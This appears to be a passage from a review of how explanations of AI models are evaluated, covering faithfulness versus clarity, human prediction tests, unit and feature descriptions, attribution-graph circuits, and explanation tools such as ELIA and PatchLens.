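The researchers didn't measure how faithful either kind of explanation was, so the study doesn't show that making an explanation clearer requires making it less faithful. It also compared explanations of different systems, since the highlights explained the existing program's decisions and the sentences explained ChatGPT's. A fairer test of whether faithfulness and clarity conflict would compare two explanations of the same decision by the same model.

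Naveed and colleagues designed the written explanations to follow people's reasoning, and say their instructions did not aim to reproduce the classifier's logic. Yet to measure understandability, they asked readers, among other things, which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Readers couldn't know that the clearer text had no established connection to how the system reached its decision. The researchers acknowledge this danger and propose that an explanation should fit both the model and the evidence in the review. They suggest combining sentences with highlights, and testing both whether the explanation matches the model and whether people can use it to question a decision.

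### Turning internal activity into sentences

An explanation in ordinary language would be more likely to be faithful if it came from the network's internal activity. Several recent methods attempt this. In LatentQA, researchers feed one model's internal activity into a second language model trained to answer questions about that activity, such as what instructions the first model is following. Activation oracles work similarly but learn from a wider range of questions. Another approach trains a model to describe its own internals, using the results of experiments on those internals as the correct answers.

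These methods may not avoid the conflict between faithfulness and accessibility. A reader can ask a question and get a sentence back, but the sentence comes from another neural network, which may be just as hard to understand as the first. Fluent text can also make claims that the evidence doesn't support. Weld describes an earlier system that trained an image classifier together with a program that wrote captions. It could explain that a bird was a Laysan albatross because of its hooked yellow beak, white neck and black back, but some of its explanations mentioned details that weren't in the picture.

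Correct answers don't prove that the second model is using the first model's activity. Suppose the first model processes a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower, and the second model, given the resulting activity, correctly identifies the topic as Paris. If a language model given only the paragraph does equally well, the answer provides no information about the first model beyond the text it was given. Some benchmarks for these methods can be solved without access to the first model's internals, so a high score on them is weak evidence of faithfulness.

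For a stronger test, researchers could train one of two models to know a password and keep it secret, then give both the same unrelated paragraph. A third model would try to name the password from the activity of each. If it succeeded only with the model that knew the password, its answer could not have come from the paragraph.

Even then, the sentence might describe information that the first model contains but doesn't use. Madsen and colleagues make this point about probes, simple programs that look for a concept in a network's activity. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network doesn't use the concept to produce its output. A sentence such as "the model is treating this user as a beginner" could have the same problem. To test it, researchers would have to change the activity that represents the user as a beginner and check whether the model started to answer as it would for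 an expert.

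## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the model

Someone who understands how a model behaves should be able to predict what it will do. Many researchers therefore test explanations by asking people to predict a model's outputs, with and without the explanations.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations of explanations into three levels, by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

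| Level | Who takes part | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended readers, doing their real work | Loan officers use explanations to look for applicants whom the model wrongly refused |
| Human-grounded | Other people, doing a simplified task | Online volunteers predict the model's decisions about invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the conditions in a rule |

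Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful, because they measure success at the task the explanation is meant for. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the results with how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Because these tests take up experts' time, human-grounded tests are cheaper and can include more people. Functionally grounded measures, such as the question counts that Craven and Shavlik used for TREPAN's trees, need no participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these measures are most appropriate once tests with people have shown that the kind of explanation is understandable.

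Success at a real task doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since even random highlights can improve people's decisions if the highlights signal when the model is right. Pinto and Paquette therefore say that application-grounded tests measure intelligibility but don't directly address faithfulness. They argue that prediction tests, which are usually human-grounded, measure both, because to predict the model, people need a true explanation that they understand.

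### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In a forward test, people see an input and predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this in four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
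4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations.

In a counterfactual test, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then reason about how changing the input would affect the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because this is easier at a large scale.

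Suppose the loan model refuses someone with a steady income, a missed payment and no guarantor, and the explanation is "refused because of the missed payment". If a researcher asks about the same applicant without the missed payment, readers will probably predict an approval, which is right. If the researcher adds a guarantor instead, the missed payment is still there, so readers may predict another refusal, but the model would approve. The explanation's score therefore depends on which changes the researcher chooses.

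Barez and colleagues give formulas for three measures of human understanding:

Explanation utility = *P*(correct prediction | with explanation) − *P*(correct prediction | no explanation)

Debugging utility = *P*(error fixed | with explanation) − *P*(error fixed | no explanation)

Agreement = κ(one person's labels, another person's labels)

Debugging utility is like explanation utility, but measures how often people repair a fault in the model. Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance. Suppose two people each read 100 explanations and decide whether each one implies an approval or a refusal, and each person chooses "approval" half the time. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A high κ doesn't show that people are right, because they may share a misunderstanding, such as taking a "positive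 contribution" to a risk score to be good news.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide the two accuracies instead of subtracting them:

Utility-*K* = (accuracy after *K* examples with explanations) / (accuracy after *K* examples without explanations)

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The two methods can give different impressions of the same results. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 96% both give a ratio of 1.2, but the differences are 10 and 16 percentage points.

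### Why one score cannot separate the two properties

People may predict a model badly because they misunderstood the explanation or because the explanation was false. Let *c* be the chance that a reader correctly works out what the explanation implies, and let φ be the chance that this implication matches the model. If there are only two possible outputs, a reader can make a correct prediction by correctly reading a true explanation or by misreading a false one. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of correct predictions is:

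score = *c*φ + (1 − *c*)(1 − φ)

The table applies this formula to three invented explanations.

| Explanation | *c* | φ | Score | Score if everyone understood it | Score if it were always true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but often false | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Confusing but nearly always true | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Mediocre on both counts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

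All three explanations score 0.68, but they need different improvements. Plainer wording could raise the confusing explanation's score to 0.95, but the often false one's score to only 0.70. A developer who knew only the overall score might spend months rewording an explanation that needed a more faithful method. Subtracting the accuracy people reach without an explanation doesn't help tell the three apart, because it lowers all their scores by the same amount.

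High scores are easier to interpret. If *c* and φ are both above one half, neither can be lower than the score. Both must therefore be at least 0.95 when the score is 0.95, but each could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1 when the score is 0.68.

With more than two possible outputs, a misreading is less likely to cancel out a false explanation, so the score gets closer to *c*φ. A low score still doesn't show which property is low, because swapping *c* and φ gives the same product.

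The errors may not be independent either. A reader who knows about lending might ignore an explanation that seems odd, and odd explanations may be false more often than others. The often-false explanation in the table would score 0.75 if every misreading happened when it was false, and 0.65 if every misreading happened when it was true.

Colin and colleagues deliberately combine faithfulness and accessibility into a single measure of usefulness. They point out that people will predict a model badly if its explanation is clear but inaccurate, or accurate but impossible to understand. A single measure is reasonable for choosing between finished methods, but it doesn't help someone who wants to improve one.

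### Asking what an explanation implies

Researchers can separate faithfulness from accessibility by asking people what an explanation implies instead of what the model will do. The answers show how well people understood the explanation. Researchers can then check whether the implication is true by running the model, without participants.

Suppose the explanation is "approves if C", where C means that the applicant has a guarantor. It implies that the loan model will refuse an applicant with a steady income, no missed payment and no guarantor, but the model approves. A reader who answers "refuse" has mispredicted the model despite understanding the explanation. A prediction test would record only an error, while the two-part test would correctly attribute it to the explanation.

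Another option is to use only explanations known to be faithful. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* because they otherwise could not tell whether people had misread an explanation or the explanation had misrepresented the model. They showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked them to judge some statements about information the explanation gave and others about information it left out.

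Participants were better at recognising what they could infer from an explanation than what they could not. They found lists of important inputs and pictures of the boundary between two decisions easiest to understand, but also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who noticed the explanation's limits.

For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. She might conclude that missed payments matter more to the model than anything else, though the bank didn't say that. She would still get full marks on a test that asked only about the missed payment. So even *c* depends on which questions are asked, and researchers need to include some whose right answer is "you can't tell from the explanation".

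In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied a similar approach to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Readers would expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered "no".

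Chen and colleagues asked people whether an explanation logically implied an answer to each follow-up question, and let them say that it implied none. They then calculated:

precision = (inferred answers that match the model's answer) / (questions for which the reader could infer an answer)

On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that are badly wrong.

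An explanation could achieve high precision by implying very little. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, the variety of questions an explanation helps to answer. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it has implications for more kinds of question.

This approach works best when an explanation has definite implications. A program can work out what "approves if C" implies for every applicant, which gives researchers an answer key. A loosely worded sentence provides no such key until someone interprets it. For example, one model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it mentioned neither turtles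 nor sharks.

Both readings are sensible, so it's unclear which readers made a mistake. Agreement between the readers was only moderate on the yes/no questions (κ = 0.504) and lower when the task was to predict which of two replies a model would prefer (κ = 0.265). Researchers could treat the majority's reading as correct, but φ would then depend on whom they asked.

Readers also have to fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. They can infer from "Omnivores can use chopsticks" that pigs can use chopsticks only if they know that pigs are omnivores. A model that hadn't learned this could answer "no" about pigs without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues still count such an answer against the explanation, because checking what the model has learned for every question would be slow and difficult.

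Prediction tests are harder to apply to open-ended outputs, because readers can rarely infer the exact text a model will write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected. A reader who expected almost anything would nearly always be right, so the method includes only cases where the explanation narrows the reader's expectations.

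### Correct predictions without understanding

People can often predict a model's output by doing its task themselves. Hase and Bansal used a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. Someone who always recognised the true sentiment would correctly predict its output 81% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, and told participants this. Colin and colleagues did the same in two of their three experiments. But the scores then don't show how well people would predict the model in everyday use, when it would be wrong on only 19% of reviews.

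The explanation can also give away the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, often come with the model's predicted probability for that case. Hase and Bansal avoided this by testing people on cases they had not seen explained. Colin and colleagues also removed the explanations during the test. Participants then have to remember what they learned, which some people in Hase and Bansal's study found difficult. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the examples to reduce this problem.

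People may also improve through practice. Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement in their second round must come from the explanations, because nothing else changed. Colin and colleagues object that participants always saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so seeing the examples again could also have helped. They instead gave each participant only one condition, which avoids this problem but introduces differences between groups.

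Accuracy rose in nine of Hase and Bansal's ten combinations of explanation method and type of data, usually by less than six points. This could be a small practice effect, or most of the explanations may have helped slightly. Practice is less likely to explain why one method produced a much bigger rise than the others, since everyone had the same practice.

Researchers must also decide whether to let people skip questions. If people can skip, a method that explains only a few cases well may look better than one that explains many cases fairly well. Hase and Bansal prevented this by requiring a prediction every time, but their results then mix guesses with real inferences. Chen and colleagues let readers decline to answer, which is one reason they need to measure generality as well as precision.

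A reader can use an explanation correctly without understanding what it is about. Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire about a neural network that detects when students are exploiting a maths tutoring program instead of learning. Participants see a grid of a student's actions and the patterns the network looks for, then decide whether any pattern matches. The grid labels the features of each action v01 to v24, without giving their meanings, so someone could get every answer right by matching shapes without knowing what the students had done. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that the questionnaire tests only surface-level understanding.

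### What the experiments found

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of the film review model and of another model that estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared LIME with four other methods, one of which showed the training example that the model treated as most similar to the current case.

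Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants predicted the outputs of image classifiers that distinguished huskies from wolves, two families of leaves, or two species of fox. They had three training sessions of five images, each followed by a test on seven new images. Six groups each saw heat maps from a different method, which highlighted the areas most important to the model. Another group saw no explanations, and a control group saw highlights unrelated to the model.

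Two later studies dealt with text. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked 36 students with a computer science background to predict the outputs of programs that classify documents as written by a person or an AI. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, before and after reading explanations that GPT-4 had written.

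The table gives some of the main results. SmoothGrad is one of the heat map methods, and SHAP, like LIME, scores the importance of each input. The figures for Colin and colleagues are from the last session, but the significance tests cover all three.

| Study | Explanation | Model's task | Accuracy without explanations | Change in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | LIME | Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | no |
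| Hase and Bansal | LIME | Income | 70.7% | +11.3 | yes |
| Colin and colleagues | SmoothGrad | Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | +15.1 | yes |
| Colin and colleagues | SmoothGrad | Leaves | 78.6% | +7.7 | yes |
| Colin and colleagues | SmoothGrad | Foxes | 58.8% | +2.6 | no |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | LIME | Detecting AI text | 74.1% | −9.7 | yes |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | SHAP | Detecting AI text | 75.5% | +2.3 | no |
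| Hong and Roth | GPT-4's own | Yes/no questions | 61.4% | +2.0 | not reported |

LIME helped people predict the income model, made little difference for film reviews and made people worse at predicting the AI text detectors. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will help with another. Hase and Bansal's positive results are also uncertain. Two of their 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, one for LIME on income data and one for the similar-example method in counterfactual tests. Even if none of the methods had an effect, about one comparison in 20 would reach that level by chance.

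Colin and colleagues found that scores on a standard faithfulness test didn't predict which heat maps would help people. They suggest that heat maps fail when the highlighted areas look alike in both classes. A map might show that a model distinguishes two foxes by their ears, but not whether it is using the ears' shape, size or colour. Such a map could be entirely faithful and still not give people enough information to predict the model's output.

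Schoenegger and colleagues also tested faithfulness, which may help explain why LIME did badly. They mixed sentences written by people with sentences written by ChatGPT, then checked whether the word each method rated most important came from the kind of text the detector had reported. SHAP passed this check 69% of the time and LIME 55%, compared with 57% for random scores. LIME's explanations may have misled people by being unfaithful. But LIME also showed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word, and Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that this difference mattered. They didn't test whether people understood what the explanations implied, so they can't separate these two possible causes. The students still rated LIME the most useful of the three methods.

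Hong and Roth conclude that GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers, but their evidence from people is weak. Participants' accuracy rose by only two points, which could easily be chance with 28 people. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

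The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the researchers changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36%, worse than guessing, when the researchers changed an assumption behind the question. Two studies of the same explanations could therefore report very different scores if they used different kinds of questions.

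### Changing faithfulness while keeping the task the same

Most studies compare methods that differ in both faithfulness and appearance, so they can't show how much faithfulness itself matters to readers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only faithfulness. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines and said that an AI sorted them into two classes. There was no AI, and each line's class depended on a small peak or dip that the researchers had hidden in it. The line's other peaks and dips were about as large, so people needed a highlight to know where to look.

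The highlight covered all of the right area for one group, and 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the others. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more.

| Overlap with the right area | Average accuracy | People who correctly described the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

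Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the explanations were almost useless once the overlap fell to 70%. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret. Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the poor highlights misled people or just didn't help.

Average accuracy was only 69% even with perfect highlights, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the errors. A few lines may have been ambiguous, but accuracy varied mainly between people. Of the 51 participants in this group, 23 scored at least 80%, and many of the others did little better than guessing. Some people in the study described only the highlights and never mentioned the line underneath, which suggests that they hadn't understood what the highlights were for.

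People who predicted the model accurately didn't always describe its rule accurately. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80%, 12 said that the AI looked for peaks and dips, nine described a different pattern and two found no pattern. Some may have recognised the right shapes without being able to put them into words, while others may have learned to use the highlights without learning the rule. Being able to predict a model isn't always enough. A refused applicant who wants to challenge a decision, for example, has to say what was wrong with it.

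### Participants and cost

Students, volunteers and paid online workers took part in these experiments, usually with no stake in the model's decisions. Baer and colleagues paid people £3 for a task that typically took 12 minutes. These workers had little reason to study a confusing explanation, whereas someone who has just lost a loan might spend an evening on it. The workers may also be better at tests than the intended readers, since Baer and colleagues accepted only people with a university degree and a record of good work on the recruitment site. The results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the intended readers would do.

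Simplified tests are fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one experiment at about $50, and Baer and colleagues paid participants about £600 in total. More precise tests cost more because they need more participants. Baer and colleagues chose groups of 50 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people, and many of the effects in these studies were smaller still.

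Testing the intended readers on their real work is harder, because there may be only a few dozen of them and their time is expensive. Some researchers use language models as participants instead, though *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can make predictions without using the explanation.

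## What people understand of units, features and circuits

### Why internals are harder to explain

In most of the prediction tests described above, participants already knew how to do the model's task. For example, they could tell a husky from a wolf and only needed to learn how the model did it. Readers have less knowledge to draw on when an explanation is about a network's internals. It may concern a number that one unit produces halfway through a calculation, which nobody comes across in everyday life. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) write that model internals "have no human-readable form".

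People can often predict a film review model's output by judging the review themselves, but they can't work out a unit's activity that way, so a correct prediction about a unit is better evidence that the explanation helped. Explanations of units also require more background knowledge. A statement about "layer 20" means nothing to someone who doesn't know that a network calculates in layers. The usual readers are therefore researchers, who have the training and can spend hours on one example, but most of the studies that scored people's answers recruited participants from outside this group.

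### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues devised a test for units in image classifiers that requires no technical knowledge. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each extreme. The participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set, without having to say what the unit responds to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

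The 18 reference images can be photographs or synthetic images. To make a synthetic image, researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the unit's activity, which should isolate whatever the unit responds to. Photographs that activate a feather unit, by contrast, probably show whole birds. A reader then can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky, but could still pass the test by choosing the picture with a bird in it.

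Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this test to find out whether people understand the units of larger models better. They compared nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. They analyzed the 76,000 responses that passed checks for attention and repeat participation.

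With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. This is the score they would get if they knew the answer in 60% of cases and guessed in the rest. Their scores were no higher for larger models or models trained on more data, and were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, a model from almost a decade earlier. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. With photographs, people's confident answers were correct more often than less confident ones for almost all the models, but with synthetic images this was true of two models at most.

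The study could have missed a small benefit from scale, because Zimmermann and colleagues designed it to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between models. The largest model was also tiny compared with current language models. The test also examines one unit at a time, so it would underestimate how well people could understand a model that represents each concept across many units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume individual units are meaningful, but point out that people did much better than chance, so the units do carry some meaning.

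Testing people on every unit is impractical. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. They released their data partly to help others automate the test.

### Less extreme images

Zimmermann and colleagues had made the test as easy as they could. For each unit, they took the strongly activating references from the 180 photographs that activated it most, and the strongly activating query images from the next 20. For two of the models, they then repeated the test with the same references but less extreme query images, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activity. Even an image at the 99th percentile is unusual, since only 1% of photographs would activate the unit more strongly.

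Accuracy fell steeply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the images became less extreme. Accuracy with synthetic references was already fairly low in the easy version, so the researchers tested these references only at the 99th percentile, where accuracy dropped close to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not always easy to understand in the harder ones.

The harder test would be unfair if strong and moderate activity reflected two different behaviours, because the references would then illustrate only one of them. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by examining the distribution of activity across the whole image collection. The distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of strongly activating images, so the references and the harder queries probably involve the same behaviour.

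The 80% score therefore shows that people can recognise the images that activate a unit most, but not that they know how it responds to other images. Researchers who test explanations only on such extreme cases are likely to overestimate how well people understand the unit.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. If a company uses a unit as an alarm that sounds only when activity is very high, its staff mainly need to know what causes very high activity. A researcher explaining a particular output needs to know more, because a unit can affect that output while only moderately active.

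### Descriptions of features in words

The explanation of a feature in a language model is usually a phrase such as "references to naval ships". In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write these descriptions. They generated several descriptions of each feature, had another model write short texts to match each description, and measured how strongly the texts activated the feature. They then trained their model to prefer the descriptions whose texts activated the feature most strongly.

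The evaluation was mostly automatic, but it included a small trial in which three people judged 50 features each. For each feature, they read a description and two texts. One text strongly activated the feature, and the other had a similar meaning but didn't activate it at all. They had to choose the text that activated the feature, without knowing which method had produced the description. Someone guessing would get an average of 25 out of 50 right.

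Some descriptions in the trial came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. The table shows the average scores and the totals for all three people.

| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 | Total correct out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.00 | 93 |
| Activation oracles | 31.67 | 95 |
| GPT | 37.33 | 112 |
| Claude | 40.67 | 122 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 131 |

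SAEExplainer's 38-answer lead over the default descriptions is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over Claude, nine answers out of 150, easily could be. He and colleagues don't report a margin of error for the trial or describe the three people's backgrounds.

The scores also combine faithfulness with accessibility, as other prediction tests do. He and colleagues give an example of a clear but false description. One feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but GPT-5 described it as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". Anyone who knows some grammar can understand that description, but it would lead them to expect the feature to respond to the wrong text.

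Descriptions can also be too broad. One feature responds to code in the Dart programming language, but its default description mentions only web development and programming in general. A text about web pages that fitted this description didn't activate the feature at all. A more specific description would be more faithful, but probably less accessible to people who have never heard of Dart.

Like the easy version of the image test, this trial compared strong activity with none, so it doesn't show whether people could predict moderate activity. The training method may make descriptions worse for this, because it rewards texts that produce the strongest activity. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions from 2 to 10, the selected descriptions got better at producing texts that activated the feature, but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.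 The researchers think choosing descriptions for strong activation narrows their meaning.

### From parts to circuits

Lindsey and colleagues argue that identifying features isn't enough to understand a model, because people also need to know how the features interact. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found groups of features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and others that make the model more likely to say a capital city or to say "Austin".

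Someone could understand all five groups and still not know how the model reached its answer, because the same labels fit two different processes. The model might get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to its capital, Austin. Or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the "Texas" features would be active but have no effect on the answer.

Replacing the model's "Texas" activity with "California" activity should change the answer to "Sacramento" if the model relies on the state, but not if it has only memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues made this change, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of the direct link, so the model seems to use both routes. A reader would need to know the connections and their strengths to predict any of these results.

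The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. If each part can affect only later ones, five parts have 10 possible connections, 80 parts have 3,160, and 585 parts have 170,820. Most of these connections are missing or too weak to matter, but someone still has to identify the ones that matter.

People may also learn little about what a part does from a description of what activates it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADAG* that they often find features that respond to similar parts of the input but push the output in opposite directions. A test of whether people know which text activates each feature would not distinguish such a pair, although confusing the two would reverse the explanation.

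Arora and colleagues also tested how far back in a text researchers must look to explain a neuron's activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the eight preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the activity depended more on text further back. A reader who sees only a short extract around the highlighted word may therefore miss what activated the neuron.

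In a language model, components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. According to *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), dozens of attention components can affect a single connection between two features. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" shows that the first affects the second, but not how the model moved the information between them. Lindsey and colleagues didn't try to explain this step and took the attention patterns for each prompt as given.

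Small misunderstandings also add up. If a reader had an 80% chance of understanding each of five parts, and the mistakes were independent, they would understand all five only 33% of the time. Real mistakes may not be independent, since a reader who recognises "Dallas" and "Austin" can guess that a feature between them represents Texas. But guessing this way can easily lead the reader to assume that the model reasons as a person would.

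According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit exactly. Someone who saw both paths labelled "addition" might wrongly assume that the model carries the one, as children learn to do at school. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had an AI model label circuits for arithmetic in another language model, and the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

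### How long experts take to read a circuit

Researchers usually study the connections between features with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and how they affected each other. They remove the parts that contributed least, then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature and label it. Next, they group related features and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. Finally, they change some of the groups inside the model to check whether the effects match the diagram.

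Anthropic said in March 2025 that understanding circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that labeling and grouping a whole graph takes one to two hours, a figure they credit to Lindsey and colleagues.

Much of that time doesn't lead to an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took one to two hours, each success would take four to eight hours of expert work. Failed attempts may take less time if researchers can tell early that a graph isn't helping, or more if they keep looking.

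These figures are researchers' estimates, not results from experiments that timed people or marked their answers. "Satisfying insight" is Lindsey and colleagues' judgement of their own understanding, and people can overrate how well they understand something. But they chose their labels and groups before changing anything inside the model, so the results of those changes could have contradicted their explanation. That is stronger evidence than a rating, although they selected the published examples because the method had worked on them.

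Even successful diagrams leave out most of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues built their graphs from a more readable network that imitates the original imperfectly, and represented the differences with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They then simplified the graphs by hand into diagrams, and describe the results as "subjectively determined". The diagrams are easier to read than the graphs, but only someone who also studies the graphs can judge what the diagrams omit.

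Annotators left out most features in 15 hand-labelled graphs from Patel and colleagues' data. They grouped an average of 34 features per graph into six or seven groups, whereas a graph typically has about 585 features at the setting used for these comparisons. They may have been right to ignore most features, since many concern punctuation or have little effect, but another researcher could reasonably make a different selection.

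Patel and colleagues note that experts reading a graph use the prompt and the surrounding features as well as the feature labels, and often work backwards from the output. A test that showed experts only a list of labels would therefore underestimate what they can learn from the whole graph.

Interpreting circuits was still slow work in 2026. Arora and colleagues describe it as an ad hoc process that requires extensive analysis, even after a circuit has been found and verified. Researchers still have to decide whether the circuit's steps form a procedure that people can follow, and whether it explains any other outputs. *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) notes that a graph still has many parts to label after researchers have removed the less important ones.

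### Students and people without AI training

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) introduces ELIA, a website intended to make these diagrams readable for more people. One page shows which input words mattered, another shows which type of task a language model's internal activity most resembles, and a third shows a circuit. An AI model writes an explanation of each diagram in ordinary language.

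Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour. They rated each page on a five-point scale and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Students who were new to language models got 95% of the questions right, those with some experience got 98%, and the most experienced got 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA made the analyses easier to understand for people with little experience.

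The scores don't establish this. The beginners averaged fewer than one mistake for every two people, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. With 18 people, only a correlation of about 0.47 or higher would have been significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. No group saw the diagrams without the AI's explanations, so the study also can't show whether the explanations helped.

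The interviews suggest that the students found the circuits harder than their scores imply. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed them, and they frequently needed the person running the session to explain the context. They preferred a page that let them explore a small part of the circuit at a time. The circuit pages still got better ratings overall than the page about important words, even though a list of important words should be more familiar.

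ELIA also checks its explanations for errors, and it confirmed 297 of 308 claims about circuits. But it checks the text against the graph, so a claim can pass even if the graph misrepresents the language model. For some claims, the AI model that wrote the text also judges whether they are correct.

Lincroft and colleagues tried a different approach with PatchLens, a website where people without AI training can experiment on a language model's internals. It shows which words the model's internal state most resembles at each layer. Users can then copy the state from one prompt into another. For example, copying part of the state for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into a prompt about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

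The researchers compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a website that teaches how language models are built. They randomly assigned people to use one of the two, gave them 13 multiple-choice questions, and analysed the answers of 61 of them. The PatchLens group got 7.44 questions right on average and the other group got 8.66. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. One question, which accounted for a quarter of the gap, used the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons hadn't taught.

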